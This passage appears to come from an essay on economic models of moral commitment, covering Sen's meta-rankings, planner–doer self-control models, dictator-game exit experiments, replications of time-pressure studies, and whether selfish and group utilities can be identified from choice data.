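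Anderson also describes experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which some players acted as firms and others as workers. The firms offered more pay than they could expect to recover from the effort they could enforce. The workers put in much more effort than the minimum, though less than the firms had asked for. Purely selfish workers would have done only the minimum, and purely other-regarding workers would have done more even without the generous offer. Many people therefore seem to behave in line with the assurance ordering, but the experiments don't show whether they also think it is a better ordering to have.

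### Would a selfish person switch?

Sen's two cooperators both gain by cooperating, but each might gain more if only the other acted morally. The table below shows the points each row's player receives, assuming that the players know each other's orderings and that two people with assurance preferences trust each other.

| | Against a selfish person | Against an assurance person | Against an other-regarding person |
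|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Assurance | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Other-regarding | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Macintosh objects that a selfish person has no good reason to adopt other-regarding preferences. A selfish partner would exploit her, and with an other-regarding partner she would give up the chance to exploit him. The assurance ordering is safer. In the table, a selfish person who adopts it gains a point against assurance people, loses one against other-regarding people and scores the same against selfish people, so she benefits from switching wherever assurance people outnumber other-regarding people.

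He also objects to the assurance ordering when the prisoners choose in secret. Each prisoner wants to cooperate if the other will, but the other will cooperate only if he expects the first to do so. Knowing each other's preferences doesn't resolve this circularity. If the choices are public, one prisoner can cooperate first and the other will follow.

Acting "as if" also creates a problem at the time of choice, because a person who still ranks outcomes selfishly can get 4 points by defecting against a partner who has already cooperated. Macintosh concludes that someone who keeps the selfish ranking of outcomes and adds an assurance ranking of actions is "conflicted, not moral", because she prefers DC to CC and also CC to DC. This assumes that both rankings are preferences in the same sense. In Sen's account, one describes what would be good for her and the other how she acts, so she can hold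 both without contradicting herself. But Sen still has to explain why she acts on the moral ranking, and his explanation is her upbringing, which doesn't guarantee that she will.

Macintosh's own solution is for people to replace their preferences entirely. His ideal player cooperates with people who share her new ordering, and defects against habitual defectors and people who would cooperate regardless. In each case, she earns at least as many points as she would with the selfish ordering. But she takes advantage of the unconditional cooperators, and few moral rankings would place her ordering above the assurance ordering. So the ordering a selfish person would benefit from adopting may not be the morally best one to have.

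### Is commitment just another preference?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees with Sen that commitment matters but denies that people choose against their preferences. He thinks economists should use "preference" for a person's ranking of the options by all considerations, including duty. Under this definition, a man who repays $500 to a lender he loathes prefers to repay it, and his commitment is one of the reasons he does. This usage is sensible because economists want a ranking that they can combine with people's beliefs to predict choices.

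Sen's other rankings are still necessary, though. Suppose a bank error keeps the $500 in the man's account and he never finds out. On Hausman's usage, he didn't get what he preferred, yet he may well be better off. To say so, an economist needs a ranking of the man's welfare as well as the ranking that explains his choice. Rowen and Dietrich describe a similar distinction in Sen's later work between a person's "well-being aspect", concerned with her own advantage, and her "agency aspect", concerned with whatever else she values.

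The man could also wish his all-things-considered ranking were different. He might think a better person would repay the money without resentment, or that a braver one would have refused to borrow it. Hausman's definition identifies which ranking is his preference, but we would still need a meta-ranking to record what he thinks of that ranking.

### Acting on someone else's goals

Sen went further in some later work and argued that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals at all, even unselfish ones. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he says that people can have reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, and that living in a society gives them reasons to consider other people's goals.

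Philip Pettit found this claim hard to accept. On the usual view, a person acts because she wants some result and believes the action will help bring it about. If she acts to further another person's goal, she has made it her own, at least for the moment. In *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005), Pettit suggests that Sen was thinking only of standing goals that fit together in a system. Commitment would then mean forming a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first.

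Sen later answered with an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sun when her neighbour asks her to pull down the blind so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would be better off reading the news, but she pulls down the blind anyway. Sen argues that she lets him pursue his goal without adopting it as her own.

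Pettit could reply that she now has the goal of being considerate. That is true if "goal" covers any reason for acting, but it hides a difference in what she is likely to do. If she wanted her neighbour to enjoy his game, she might lend him a charger when his battery ran low, but if she only accepts that she shouldn't stand in his way, she will pull down the blind and go back to her book. A single utility function could still represent her if it included a penalty for refusing reasonable requests. Sen's claim is therefore more convincing as an account of her reasons than as a proof that no such function exists.

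Schmid (2005), in *Beyond Self-Goal Choice*, defends Sen differently. He accepts that nobody can act on another individual's goal without adopting it, but argues that some goals are shared and don't reduce to the goals of the individuals who share them. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs have such a goal, since each has a part to play and neither is helping the other with a private project. The two prisoners could also share a goal like this if they think of "us" as getting 3 points each. Margolis's group-mindedness is different, because G is one person's own estimate of what is good for the group, and she could have it without sharing a goal with anybody.

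### What a weight can't express

Suppose two men drive to work every day. One is content to drive, while the other wishes he preferred the bus. A two-utility model fitted to their commutes would give both men the same low weight on the common good. But their meta-rankings differ, and the difference may show up in other choices. The second man might vote for a bus lane, or choose a flat without a parking space, hoping to change his habits.

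A person can also rank preference orderings for purely selfish reasons. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes prefers another ordering to his own, even if he is thinking only of his health. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* applies Sen's idea of commitment to that case. In terms of S and G, the smoker's conflict lies entirely within S.

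A meta-ranking can also cover orderings that no weight produces. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose your utility is your own points plus a weight times your partner's. As the weight rises from zero, your ordering changes at 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Weight on your partner's points | Your ordering, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | DC, CC, DD, CD |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | CC, DC, CD, DD |
| Between 1 and 2 | CC, CD, DC, DD |
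| Above 2 | CD, CC, DD, DC |

Of the 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, a weight of this kind can produce only these four. The assurance ordering isn't among them, because with these payoffs your choice under such a weight doesn't depend on what your partner does. A single function can still produce it by subtracting half the difference between the two scores from your own, which gives 3 for CC, 2.5 for DC, 2 for DD and −0.5 for CD. So a person can have assurance preferences without a meta-ranking, which she needs only to judge that those preferences are better to have than selfish ones.

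### Which ordering does the person act on?

A meta-ranking ranks orderings by how good they would be to have, but it doesn't predict which one will govern a person's choices. Three people could all put the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the selfish ordering last, and each could act on a different one without contradicting that ranking. The fair-share weight at least predicts that a person will be less willing to give after a large gift.

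Assuming that people act on the ordering they rank highest would rule out much of what Sen wanted to describe, because nobody would ever fall short of their own standards. The reluctant driver, for example, would take the bus. A weaker rule might be that a person acts on the best ordering she trusts other people to share. This would explain why someone who admires the other-regarding ordering cooperates only with people she trusts, but not why a man drives past a half-empty bus, since his own habit keeps him from taking it.

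Some theorists have tried to connect choices with meta-rankings more formally. The standard axiom of revealed preference requires a person's choices to be consistent, so that an observer can infer a ranking from them. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) looks for alternatives that are compatible with Sen's criticisms and that relate choices to underlying preferences even when people don't consistently maximise anything. Such an axiom may help an observer interpret past choices, but predicting future ones also requires some account of what determines which ordering a person acts on. The smoker may rank the orderings the same way on the day he gives up and on the day he starts again, in which case something else must explain his relapse, such as the strength of the craving or how tired he is of resisting it.

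## What if the two selves struggle for control instead of sharing a budget?

A smoker can wish he didn't want cigarettes and light one anyway, and a meta-ranking doesn't predict when he will. Economists have tried to predict this with models of self-control in which one self plans and another acts. The planning self can restrain the acting self, but doing so lowers the person's utility. Economists built these models to explain saving and impulse, not morality, but the same structure can describe someone who means to be fair and is tempted not to be.

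### The planner and the doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) presents an early model of this kind. In a background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed it as an account of people who fail to carry out their best plan even when they can work out what it is.

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in a working paper with the same title, discuss Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest for many years. An ordinary savings account looked better in every way, but people still joined the clubs. Shefrin and Thaler think they did so because the clubs helped them control their spending. The standard theory misses this motive because it holds that nobody gains by restricting their own choices.

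In the model, a person consists of one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against the person's whole future income and spend it at once. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers, so she wants to spread the money out.

The planner can limit a doer's spending with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing. She can also make him feel guilty about spending, which makes him want to spend less but also reduces his pleasure in what he does spend. She adds guilt until a little more would hurt today's doer as much as it would help later ones. Rules avoid the guilt but allow fewer exceptions. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who makes an employee follow a scoring formula for loans. The employee could make better decisions by interviewing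 applicants if he cared about the bank's profits, but he may not.

In charitable giving, a monthly standing order similarly works like a rule, while someone who waits for each appeal has to rely on her conscience. But the planner's utility, unlike G, depends only on the satisfaction of her own doers, so her guilt serves her lifetime self-interest. To apply the model to morality, we have to let the planner care about other people as well. Margolis's fair-share rule could then determine how much she plans to give, but she would still have to get the doer to give it.

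### What resisting costs

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, specify the cost of control more exactly. Their model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each living for one period. In each period, the long-run self chooses how much self-control to use, and using it lowers both selves' utility. The short-run self then does whatever it likes best. The cost of getting it to take a particular action depends on how much it would have enjoyed that action and how much it would have enjoyed the most tempting one available.

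In the simplest version, the displeasure of resisting temptation is proportional to the pleasure given up. Suppose a woman lives off her savings, next year matters nine tenths as much to her as this year, and her utility is the logarithm of what she spends. If self-control took no effort, she would spend 10 percent of her savings each year. If the displeasure of resisting equals the pleasure she gives up, the model implies that she spends about 18 percent. She still saves most of her money, but she spends more than she would like because saving is unpleasant.

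Fudenberg and Levine prove that the struggle between the selves has the same result as a single decision-maker maximising long-run utility minus the control cost. They say the model can equally well describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

They also argue that the cost should rise more than proportionally with the temptation. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin, who asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 percent of those remembering two. When the desserts were only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. If memorising a number uses up the capacity for self-control, resisting a strong temptation should use it up too, making each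 further bit of resistance harder.

The model also explains why a player in the public goods experiments might treat $5 as a separate budget, which Margolis's rules did not. The long-run self decides at the bank how much cash to carry, to avoid having to resist temptation later, and the short-run self then compares any small sum with that cash. Fudenberg and Levine point out that many people give something to a homeless person but few empty their pockets, though either amount would be trivial compared with their total wealth.

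### How an unchosen theft changes the choice

Fudenberg and Levine assume that the two selves agree about the present and differ only over the future. That assumption often doesn't fit a moral temptation, because the planner may think that keeping the money is wrong today. Fudenberg and Levine note that a related model by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer allows the tempting utility to differ from the one used to judge the options. The following example, with illustrative numbers, combines that feature with a cost of self-control that rises faster than the temptation.

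A man can keep some money or split it with a stranger. His planner values keeping it at 10 and splitting it at 12, while his doer values them at 10 and 5. The temptation forgone is the doer's value for the most tempting option available minus the doer's value for the option chosen. Controlling the doer reduces the planner's value for an option by 0.04 times the square of the temptation forgone. The man chooses the option with the highest planner's value after this reduction.

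If he splits the money, the doer gives up 5, which lowers the value of splitting by 0.04 × 25, or 1. Splitting is then worth 11 and keeping is worth 10, so he splits.

Now suppose he could also steal the stranger's wallet, which is worth 20 to the doer and 0 to the planner.

| Available options | Keep | Split | Steal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or split | 10 − 0 = 10 | 12 − 1 = 11 | | Split |
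| Keep, split or steal | 10 − 4 = 6 | 12 − 9 = 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Keep |

He doesn't steal the wallet, but he no longer splits the money. Keeping the money now also takes self-control, since it means giving up the wallet, and the extra effort of being generous as well is too much for him. With these numbers, this happens if the theft is worth between 12.5 and about 25.8 to the doer. Below that range he still splits, and above it he steals.

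This is menu dependence, where adding or removing a third option that isn't chosen changes the choice between the other two. A function that gives each option a fixed score can't reproduce both of the man's choices, because it would have to score splitting above keeping to match the first and below keeping to match the second. A single function can reproduce them if it includes the temptation he gives up, as Fudenberg and Levine's single maximisation does. But its scores then depend on which options are available, and Isaac conceded that this is one of the cases where his defence of a single function would not help.

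Adding the option to steal the wallet does not reverse his choice if self-control lowers his utility in proportion to the temptation he forgoes. Suppose he loses 0.2 for each unit forgone. When splitting and keeping are the only options, splitting is worth 11 and keeping is worth 10. When he can also steal the wallet, splitting is worth 9 and keeping is worth 8. Both values fall by 2, so he still splits.

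Fudenberg and Levine give an example with the same structure, adapted from one by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini. A person chooses broccoli over frozen yogurt but switches to the yogurt when ice cream is also available. The yogurt is a compromise, just as keeping the money is a compromise for the man with the wallet within reach.

Mental effort can have the same effect as a stronger temptation. In Fudenberg and Levine's preferred version of the model, the load on a person's mind adds to the temptation before the cost formula applies. For the man in the example, a load equal to 10 units of temptation would have the same effect as the wallet on his choice between keeping and splitting, and any load above 2.5 units would stop him splitting. Costly self-control could therefore explain why the tired man pockets the extra change that he would have handed back in the morning.

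The model also predicts that people will be more generous when they may not have to pay. Suppose splitting is worth only 2 to the doer, so that choosing it has a control cost of 2.56 and gains the planner 2. The man keeps the money because the control cost exceeds the gain. Now suppose he must decide before a coin toss determines whether there is any money. The planner's expected gain halves to 1, but the control cost falls to a quarter, 0.64, because the temptation has also halved, so he chooses to split. Fudenberg and Levine similarly predict that more people will choose fruit for dessert when they have a smaller chance of getting any dessert.

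A reversal in a real experiment could also occur because the option to steal makes keeping the money look fairly decent, and the man may feel that he has already behaved well by not stealing. An experimenter could test this by replacing the theft with an option that is just as wicked but not tempting, such as destroying the stranger's money for no gain. That option might still make keeping the money look decent, but it wouldn't use up any self-control.

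### Paying to leave

The theft example assumes that the doer is the selfish one. If he is, the planner should want to remove selfish options in advance. The man's best outcome is worth 11 when he can either keep or split, but 12 when he can only split, so he should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit to make the split automatic.

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) found people paying to do the opposite. They used the dictator game, in which the dictator divides a sum of money and the other player has to accept the result. Forty dictators at Carnegie Mellon University each decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient. Before the recipients heard about the game, the experimenters offered each dictator $9 to leave instead. If the dictator left, the recipient would get nothing and would never know that there had been money to divide.

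Eleven of the 40 took the $9 and left, though each could have had $10 by staying and giving nothing. They could also have stayed, kept $9 and given the recipient $1. So if S counts only the dictator's money and G only the benefit of money to others, no weighting of the two makes leaving the best choice.

In a second experiment, 9 of 21 dictators (43 percent) left the same game, but only 1 of 24 (4 percent) left a private version, in which the recipient would receive any gift as an "additional payment" for an unrelated task. The difference is statistically significant, although the samples are small and the rate in the ordinary game varied from 28 to 43 percent. The result also counts against some other explanations. If dictators left because they disliked having to choose, or because they thought the experimenters wanted them to, they should have left the private game too.

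Across the two ordinary games, 43 dictators had decided to give something before they heard about the $9, and 17 of them left. They resemble the man who would pay to be out when the charity collector calls. Dana and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which a caller whose accent was meant to sound Black pretended that he had used his last coin on a wrong number and needed someone to ring for a tow truck. White liberals were more likely than white conservatives to help if he asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

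One could describe the dictators who left as having a selfish planner and a generous doer, with the planner removing the temptation to give. But a purely generous impulse would be just as strong in the private game. What the dictators seem to have wanted to avoid is disappointing someone who knew about the money. Dana and colleagues suggest a utility function for this:

money kept − a × (the gap between the gift and what the dictator thinks the recipient expects).

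Suppose she thinks he expects $5. If a is 0.5, giving nothing is worth 10 − 2.5, or 7.5, and giving $5 is worth 5. She would give nothing if she stayed, but she would rather leave with $9. If a is 1.5, giving nothing is worth only 2.5, so she would give $5 if she stayed, and she has even more reason to leave. Anyone with an a above 0.2 should take the $9.

This can't be the whole explanation, because 26 of the 61 dictators in the ordinary games gave something and stayed. According to the formula, a person who cares enough about the recipient's expectations to give him $5 should prefer the $9. Some of these dictators probably wanted the recipient to have the money, and others may have felt it would be shabby to back out of a gift.

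### Is the first impulse generous?

If the doer acts on impulse, quick decisions should reveal his preferences. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) tests whether people are selfish by instinct and cooperate only through self-control, or cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they reflect. In its ten studies using economic games, people who decided faster were more cooperative. In one anonymous four-player game, people who had to decide quickly contributed more to a common project than people who had to wait. If this is right, the theft example has the two selves reversed, at least for ordinary cooperation.

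Fast deciders may differ from slow ones in many ways, so comparing people given a deadline with people forced to wait provides better evidence. Later attempts to repeat that comparison had mixed results, so Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 replications whose plans had been registered in advance. When they left out everyone who had not obeyed the time limits, as the original analysis did, people under time pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more than people who had to wait, compared with 15.31 points in the original study. But Medical Xpress (2017) reports that time pressure had little or no effect when those people were included.

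Excluding people who miss a deadline can create a difference in average giving even if the deadline changes nobody's mind. Suppose half the players in a game give 80 percent of their money and decide quickly, while the other half give 40 percent and hesitate. The average gift is 60 percent, with or without a deadline. If half the hesitant players miss the deadline and the researcher drops them, the average rises to 67 percent. A researcher who compared this with the 60 percent from a group that had to wait would wrongly conclude that the deadline had made people more generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with this kind of selection and with no causal effect.

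FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2017 report and two other attempts, from 2014 and 2018, and marks all three as failed. So the claim that people are generally more cooperative when they decide quickly now looks weak. But the average effect could be near zero because some people's first impulse is generous and others' is selfish. A near-zero average also doesn't support the opposite claim, that cooperation usually takes self-control.

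Even if time pressure does affect generosity, a single self could explain it. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, predict such effects without assuming any self-control. They use a drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about her options until one is far enough ahead. If she has to hurry, she settles for less evidence and makes more mistakes. Someone who would choose selfishly nine times out of ten with time to think might do so only seven times out of ten in a rush, so her generous choices would triple through errors alone. The model also predicts that a mostly generous person would become more selfish under pressure. As in the public goods experiments, some generosity may be error, and Hutcherson and colleagues report that reward signals in the brain support this prediction.

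### Shame in front of other people

The people who paid to leave seem to have worried about how they would look. *Ashamed to be selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) models this worry. A person first chooses a set of options in private, then picks one of them while the recipient watches. She feels shame if her pick isn't the best in the set by her own idea of what is right. Nobody sees her choose the set, so she can avoid shame by choosing one with nothing better in it than the option she plans to pick.

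Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman privately values keeping $10 at 10, leaving with $9 at 9 and splitting the $10 at 7. Her moral standard scores splitting at 5 and keeping at 0. If the recipient knows about the game, she feels shame, which lowers her utility by 0.8 for every point her choice scores below the best one available. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 4, or 6, so she would split. But splitting is worth only 7, so she would rather leave with $9 than play. If the recipient will never know about the game, she feels no shame, so she stays and keeps everything.

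The arithmetic is close to that of the planner–doer example, since both subtract something for an option she passes up. But the control cost comes from resisting a selfish option, while shame comes from turning down a kind one, so different extra options matter in the two models. If the woman could also steal, she would still split in the shame model, because theft doesn't raise the moral standard. Now suppose she could instead take $3 and have the experimenter give the recipient $20, an option that scores 8 by her moral standard and is worth 4 to her privately. Splitting falls to 4.6 because it is no longer the most moral option, and keeping falls to 3.6. She still splits, but she is much keener to leave. If shame grew more than proportionally with the shortfall, adding the kinder option could even lead someone who had been keeping the money to split it, the reverse of the effect of adding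 theft in the planner–doer example.

It is less clear how much giving depends on an audience. Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, compared an ordinary anonymous game with one whose recipients did not know where the money came from or even that they were in an experiment. They concluded that dictators who still give act from their own concern, not because of outside pressure. Dana and colleagues' private game partly supports this conclusion. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary game run alongside it, but with so few players the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 24 private dictators, 13 gave something to a person who would never know that the dictator had a choice. The shame model can allow for such gifts, because a person may privately rank giving first, but then shame does not explain them.

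## Can two utilities be recovered from what a person chooses?

The dictators who gave money even in the private game may have cared about the recipient, or they may just have enjoyed doing good. The simplest two-utility model has an identification problem, because even unlimited data on people's choices can't single out one set of utilities and weights unless the observer adds an assumption about what self-interest includes.

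### One set of choices, many pairs of utilities

Suppose a woman maximises S + λG, where λ is the fixed weight she puts on the good of the group. (A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a W of 2.) Keeping a sum of money scores 10 on S and 0 on G, while giving it away scores 4 on S and 20 on G. If λ is 0.5, keeping is worth 10 and giving is worth 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, so she gives.

Another woman is an egoist who enjoys the good that her gifts do. Her self-utility is the altruist's S plus half of G, and she puts no separate weight on the group. Keeping is again worth 10 and giving 14. An observer can shift any amount c of G into self-utility in this way, because

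(S + cG) + (λ − c)G = S + λG.

| Person | c | Self-utility of keeping | Self-utility of giving | Weight on G | Total for keeping | Total for giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 14 |
| Egoist who enjoys doing good | 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Saint who hates doing good | −0.5 | 10 | −6 | 1 | 10 | 14 |
| Enthusiast with a grudge against the group | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | −0.3 | 10 | 14 |

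These four people would make the same choices from any other set of options too, because their totals match for every option, so watching them for longer wouldn't tell them apart. But the difference matters when somebody asks who gains from a charity appeal. From the same evidence, an economist could record a loss of 6 for the altruist or a gain of 4 for the egoist.

### Assuming that self-interest stops at one's own payoff

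The usual remedy is to assume that S depends only on the person's own payoff. Let S be the woman's payoff, x, and let G be other people's payoff, y. This rules out the egoist's self-utility, x + 0.5y, because it depends on what others receive. The observer can now measure λ by finding how much others must gain before she will give up $1. If the threshold is $2.50, λ is 0.4.

This works only if x and y vary independently. If the observer always sees her divide $10, and each dollar she gives is worth $3 to others, then y is always 3 × (10 − x). Any function of y is then also a function of x alone, so G can again be treated as part of self-utility. The experimenter has to vary the price of giving or the sum to be divided.

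The observer also has to decide whether to count the woman as part of her own group. If she is counted, G is x + y and she maximises x + λ(x + y), so the same rate of exchange implies a λ of two thirds instead of 0.4.

Even then, the size of λ, like that of Margolis's W, depends on the units of G. Comparing two people's λ is also risky. A rich woman may have a higher λ than a poor man just because a dollar of her own means less to her.

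The assumption about S is reasonable for many purposes, but it settles the question partly by definition. If the egoist takes pleasure in other people's good, the observer now counts that pleasure as part of G and classifies her gift as a sacrifice, and none of her choices could prove him wrong.

### Explaining any pattern with enough orderings

Choices that change with the menu look like better evidence of two utilities, since no fixed score for each option can produce them. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many orderings an observer needs to explain a person's choices from every possible menu, if the person can use different orderings for different menus. An ordering explains a choice if it ranks the chosen option above everything else on that menu.

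With N options, N − 1 orderings can explain any pattern of choices. Let b be an option that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other options has its own ordering, which ranks that option first and b second. When she chooses something other than b, the ordering with her choice at the top explains it. When she chooses b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the missing option's ordering ranks b above everything else on the menu.

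Two orderings can therefore explain any pattern of choices over three options. The man in the theft example split the money when he could only keep or split it, but kept it when he could also steal a wallet. He might have ranked the options split, steal, keep for the short menu and keep, steal, split for the long one. But the ordering steal, split, keep, which ranks theft first, explains his choice to split the money just as well.

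When a person has more options to choose from, two orderings can explain a smaller share of the possible choice patterns. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns that need the full N − 1 orderings approaches 100 percent.

But the number of orderings is a poor guide to the number of motives. Suppose a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. With 16 possible slices, an observer who knows nothing about manners needs four orderings to explain her choices. Isaac points out that her choices look inconsistent because the observer describes the slices only by size. If a voter always picks the middle candidate from menus drawn from 100 possible candidates, explaining his choices takes at least 41 orderings and at most 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that he might be better described as balancing two opposed considerations in every choice, which is much closer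 to S and G.

They also describe two procedures that use a moral score and a selfish score. Take these invented numbers for a woman's weekend.

| Option | Moral score | Selfish score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 10 |
| Help at a shelter for an hour | 3 | 7 |
| Help all weekend | 10 | 1 |

In one procedure, a person chooses the most moral option available unless its selfish score is below 5, in which case she chooses the option with the highest selfish score. If she can only stay at home or help at a shelter for an hour, she helps. If she can also help all weekend, that becomes the most moral option, but its selfish score is below 5, so she stays at home.

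In the other procedure, she does the most moral thing only if its moral score is above 5, and otherwise does what she selfishly prefers. She won't go out for the hour, but she will give up the whole weekend. A single ordering, with the weekend first, home second and the hour third, reproduces all her choices. Both procedures use two utilities, but only the one that limits how much she will sacrifice produces choices that no single ordering can explain.

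### Compromises between several selves

Each choice might be a compromise between the orderings, rather than following one ordering at a time. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, infer a person's simultaneous, conflicting preferences from her choices and use them to judge whether she is better off. More than one set of preferences usually fits her choices, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on the change in her welfare.

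In a later paper, *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (2015), Green and Hojman give each preference a strength and consider a broad family of rules for combining them. The main condition is that if a person chooses an option, moving it up in one of her preferences never makes her drop it. They prove that almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices, provided the observer is free to pick the preferences and their strengths. Choice data alone therefore cannot refute the general model.

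Allowing only two preferences changes this. In their example, a person can keep a whole dollar, split it 75–25 with someone else or split it 50–50. She takes the larger share when offered any two of these options, but the 75–25 split when offered all three. Suppose her selfish preference has a strength of 0.6 and her generous preference, which ranks the options in reverse, a strength of 0.4. On a menu of two, each preference gives 1 point to its favourite, so the selfish option wins by 0.6 to 0.4. On a menu of three, suppose each preference also gives 0.7 points to its second choice. The whole dollar then scores 0.6, the 50–50 split 0.4 and the 75–25 split 0.7.

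But with these two preferences she can't choose in a circle, because the stronger one decides every pair on which they disagree. Nor can she choose the 50–50 split from all three options after rejecting it in both pairs. Green and Hojman show that no rule in the family they study can produce either pattern from two preferences over three options. Of the 24 possible patterns, a single ordering can explain 6, two preferences that compromise can explain at most 12, and two orderings that take turns can explain all 24. Psychologists have observed people making choices that the compromise model rules out.

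Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, reach a similar conclusion for models in which the researcher has fully specified how the selves combine. Such a model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. The number of inconsistencies between menus that a model is guaranteed to explain rises linearly with the number of selves. Margolis's theory is therefore easier to test because it insists on exactly two utilities, although choices alone can't establish that two is the right number.

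### Goals and mistakes

So far the observer has assumed that people choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They separate a person's reward function, which describes what she wants, from her planner, the process that turns those wants into actions, including its biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

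Suppose a man gives a charity $10 of his $100. He may care about the charity and act sensibly. He may want to harm it but be so bad at pursuing his aims that he always does the opposite. Or he may want nothing and act from habit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation can't rule out any of these accounts.

Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, probably doesn't reveal what the man really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner. By this measure, the explanation that he wants to harm the charity is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to help it, because reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. The explanation that he wants nothing is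 simpler still, since the program only has to describe his behaviour. A realistic account of human goals and biases probably needs a longer program than that. Their argument depends partly on the programming language, and they defend it for "reasonable" languages without a complete proof.

Regret is the difference between the best that someone could do for a person's true goals and what they actually achieve. Without any assumption about the person's rationality, anyone who acts on a guess about those goals that merely fits the person's behaviour can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

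Nobody believes that there is a man who always does the reverse of what he wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we have to assume there isn't, because we can't establish it from behaviour. They call assumptions of this kind normative, and infer that people share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

Milder cases are harder to interpret. A small contribution in a public goods game, for example, may be generosity or a mistake. Raising the stakes can help tell the two apart, but only if people make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake. The experimenter must still decide how much of any generosity comes from S and how much from G.

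### How consistent are people who give?

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving, which is necessary to measure λ. They recruited 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to her if she kept it or 1 point to the other student if she passed it on. In another, each of the 40 was worth 1 point to her or 3 to the other student. Most students made eight such decisions and the rest made eleven. The experimenters then picked one decision at random and paid 10 cents a point.

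GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is a test of whether one function could have produced all of a person's choices. Suppose a student has 40 tokens to keep or pass to another student. When a token is worth three points if kept and one if passed, she passes them all, so she gets 0 points and he gets 40. She could have had 42 for herself and 26 for him. When a token is worth one point if kept and three if passed, she keeps them all, so she gets 40 and he gets 0. She could have had 26 for herself and 42 for him. Each time, she turned down an option that gives both students more than her other choice does. If she likes more points for either of them, no single function of the two payoffs fits both choices.

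Of the 176 students, 18 broke this or a related axiom, and Andreoni and Miller judged that only three did so seriously. More than 98 percent therefore behaved almost exactly as if they were maximising one function. The test was fairly demanding, since someone choosing at random would have broken the axioms 78 percent of the time with eight decisions and 95 percent with eleven.

A simple function exactly fitted the choices of 43 percent of the students. Forty students kept everything, 25 always gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. In terms of S and G, the selfish students have a λ of 0, and those who maximised the total have a λ of 1. No fixed weight on the other student's points fits the choices of the equal splitters. Both of the decisions described above allow a split of 30 points each, and they chose it whether a token was worth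 more to the other student or to themselves, so their G would have to include equality.

This is strong evidence that altruism can be orderly, but not evidence against a second utility. S + λG is one function of the two payoffs, so anyone who maximises it passes the test. Smith, with the S, G and rising weight from the earlier fair-share example, would also pass if he treated each budget separately. With only two payoffs to consider, he chooses each division at exactly one price, and a single well-behaved function can reproduce all those choices.

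Margolis's first rule also had little chance to operate in the experiment. Each student made all her decisions before any money changed hands, and only one of them would count, so she had not yet given anything when she made each decision.

An extra task for 34 of the students showed a different limit. The experimenters fixed the division of points and let the student choose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If she had 10 points and the other student had 130, choosing 10 cents would give them $1 and $13, while choosing 6 cents would give them 60 cents and $7.80. Eight of the 34 chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the other student had more points. If S is one's own money and G is the other person's money, both utilities are highest at 10 cents, so no positive weights can explain those choices.

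### Evidence that could separate S from G

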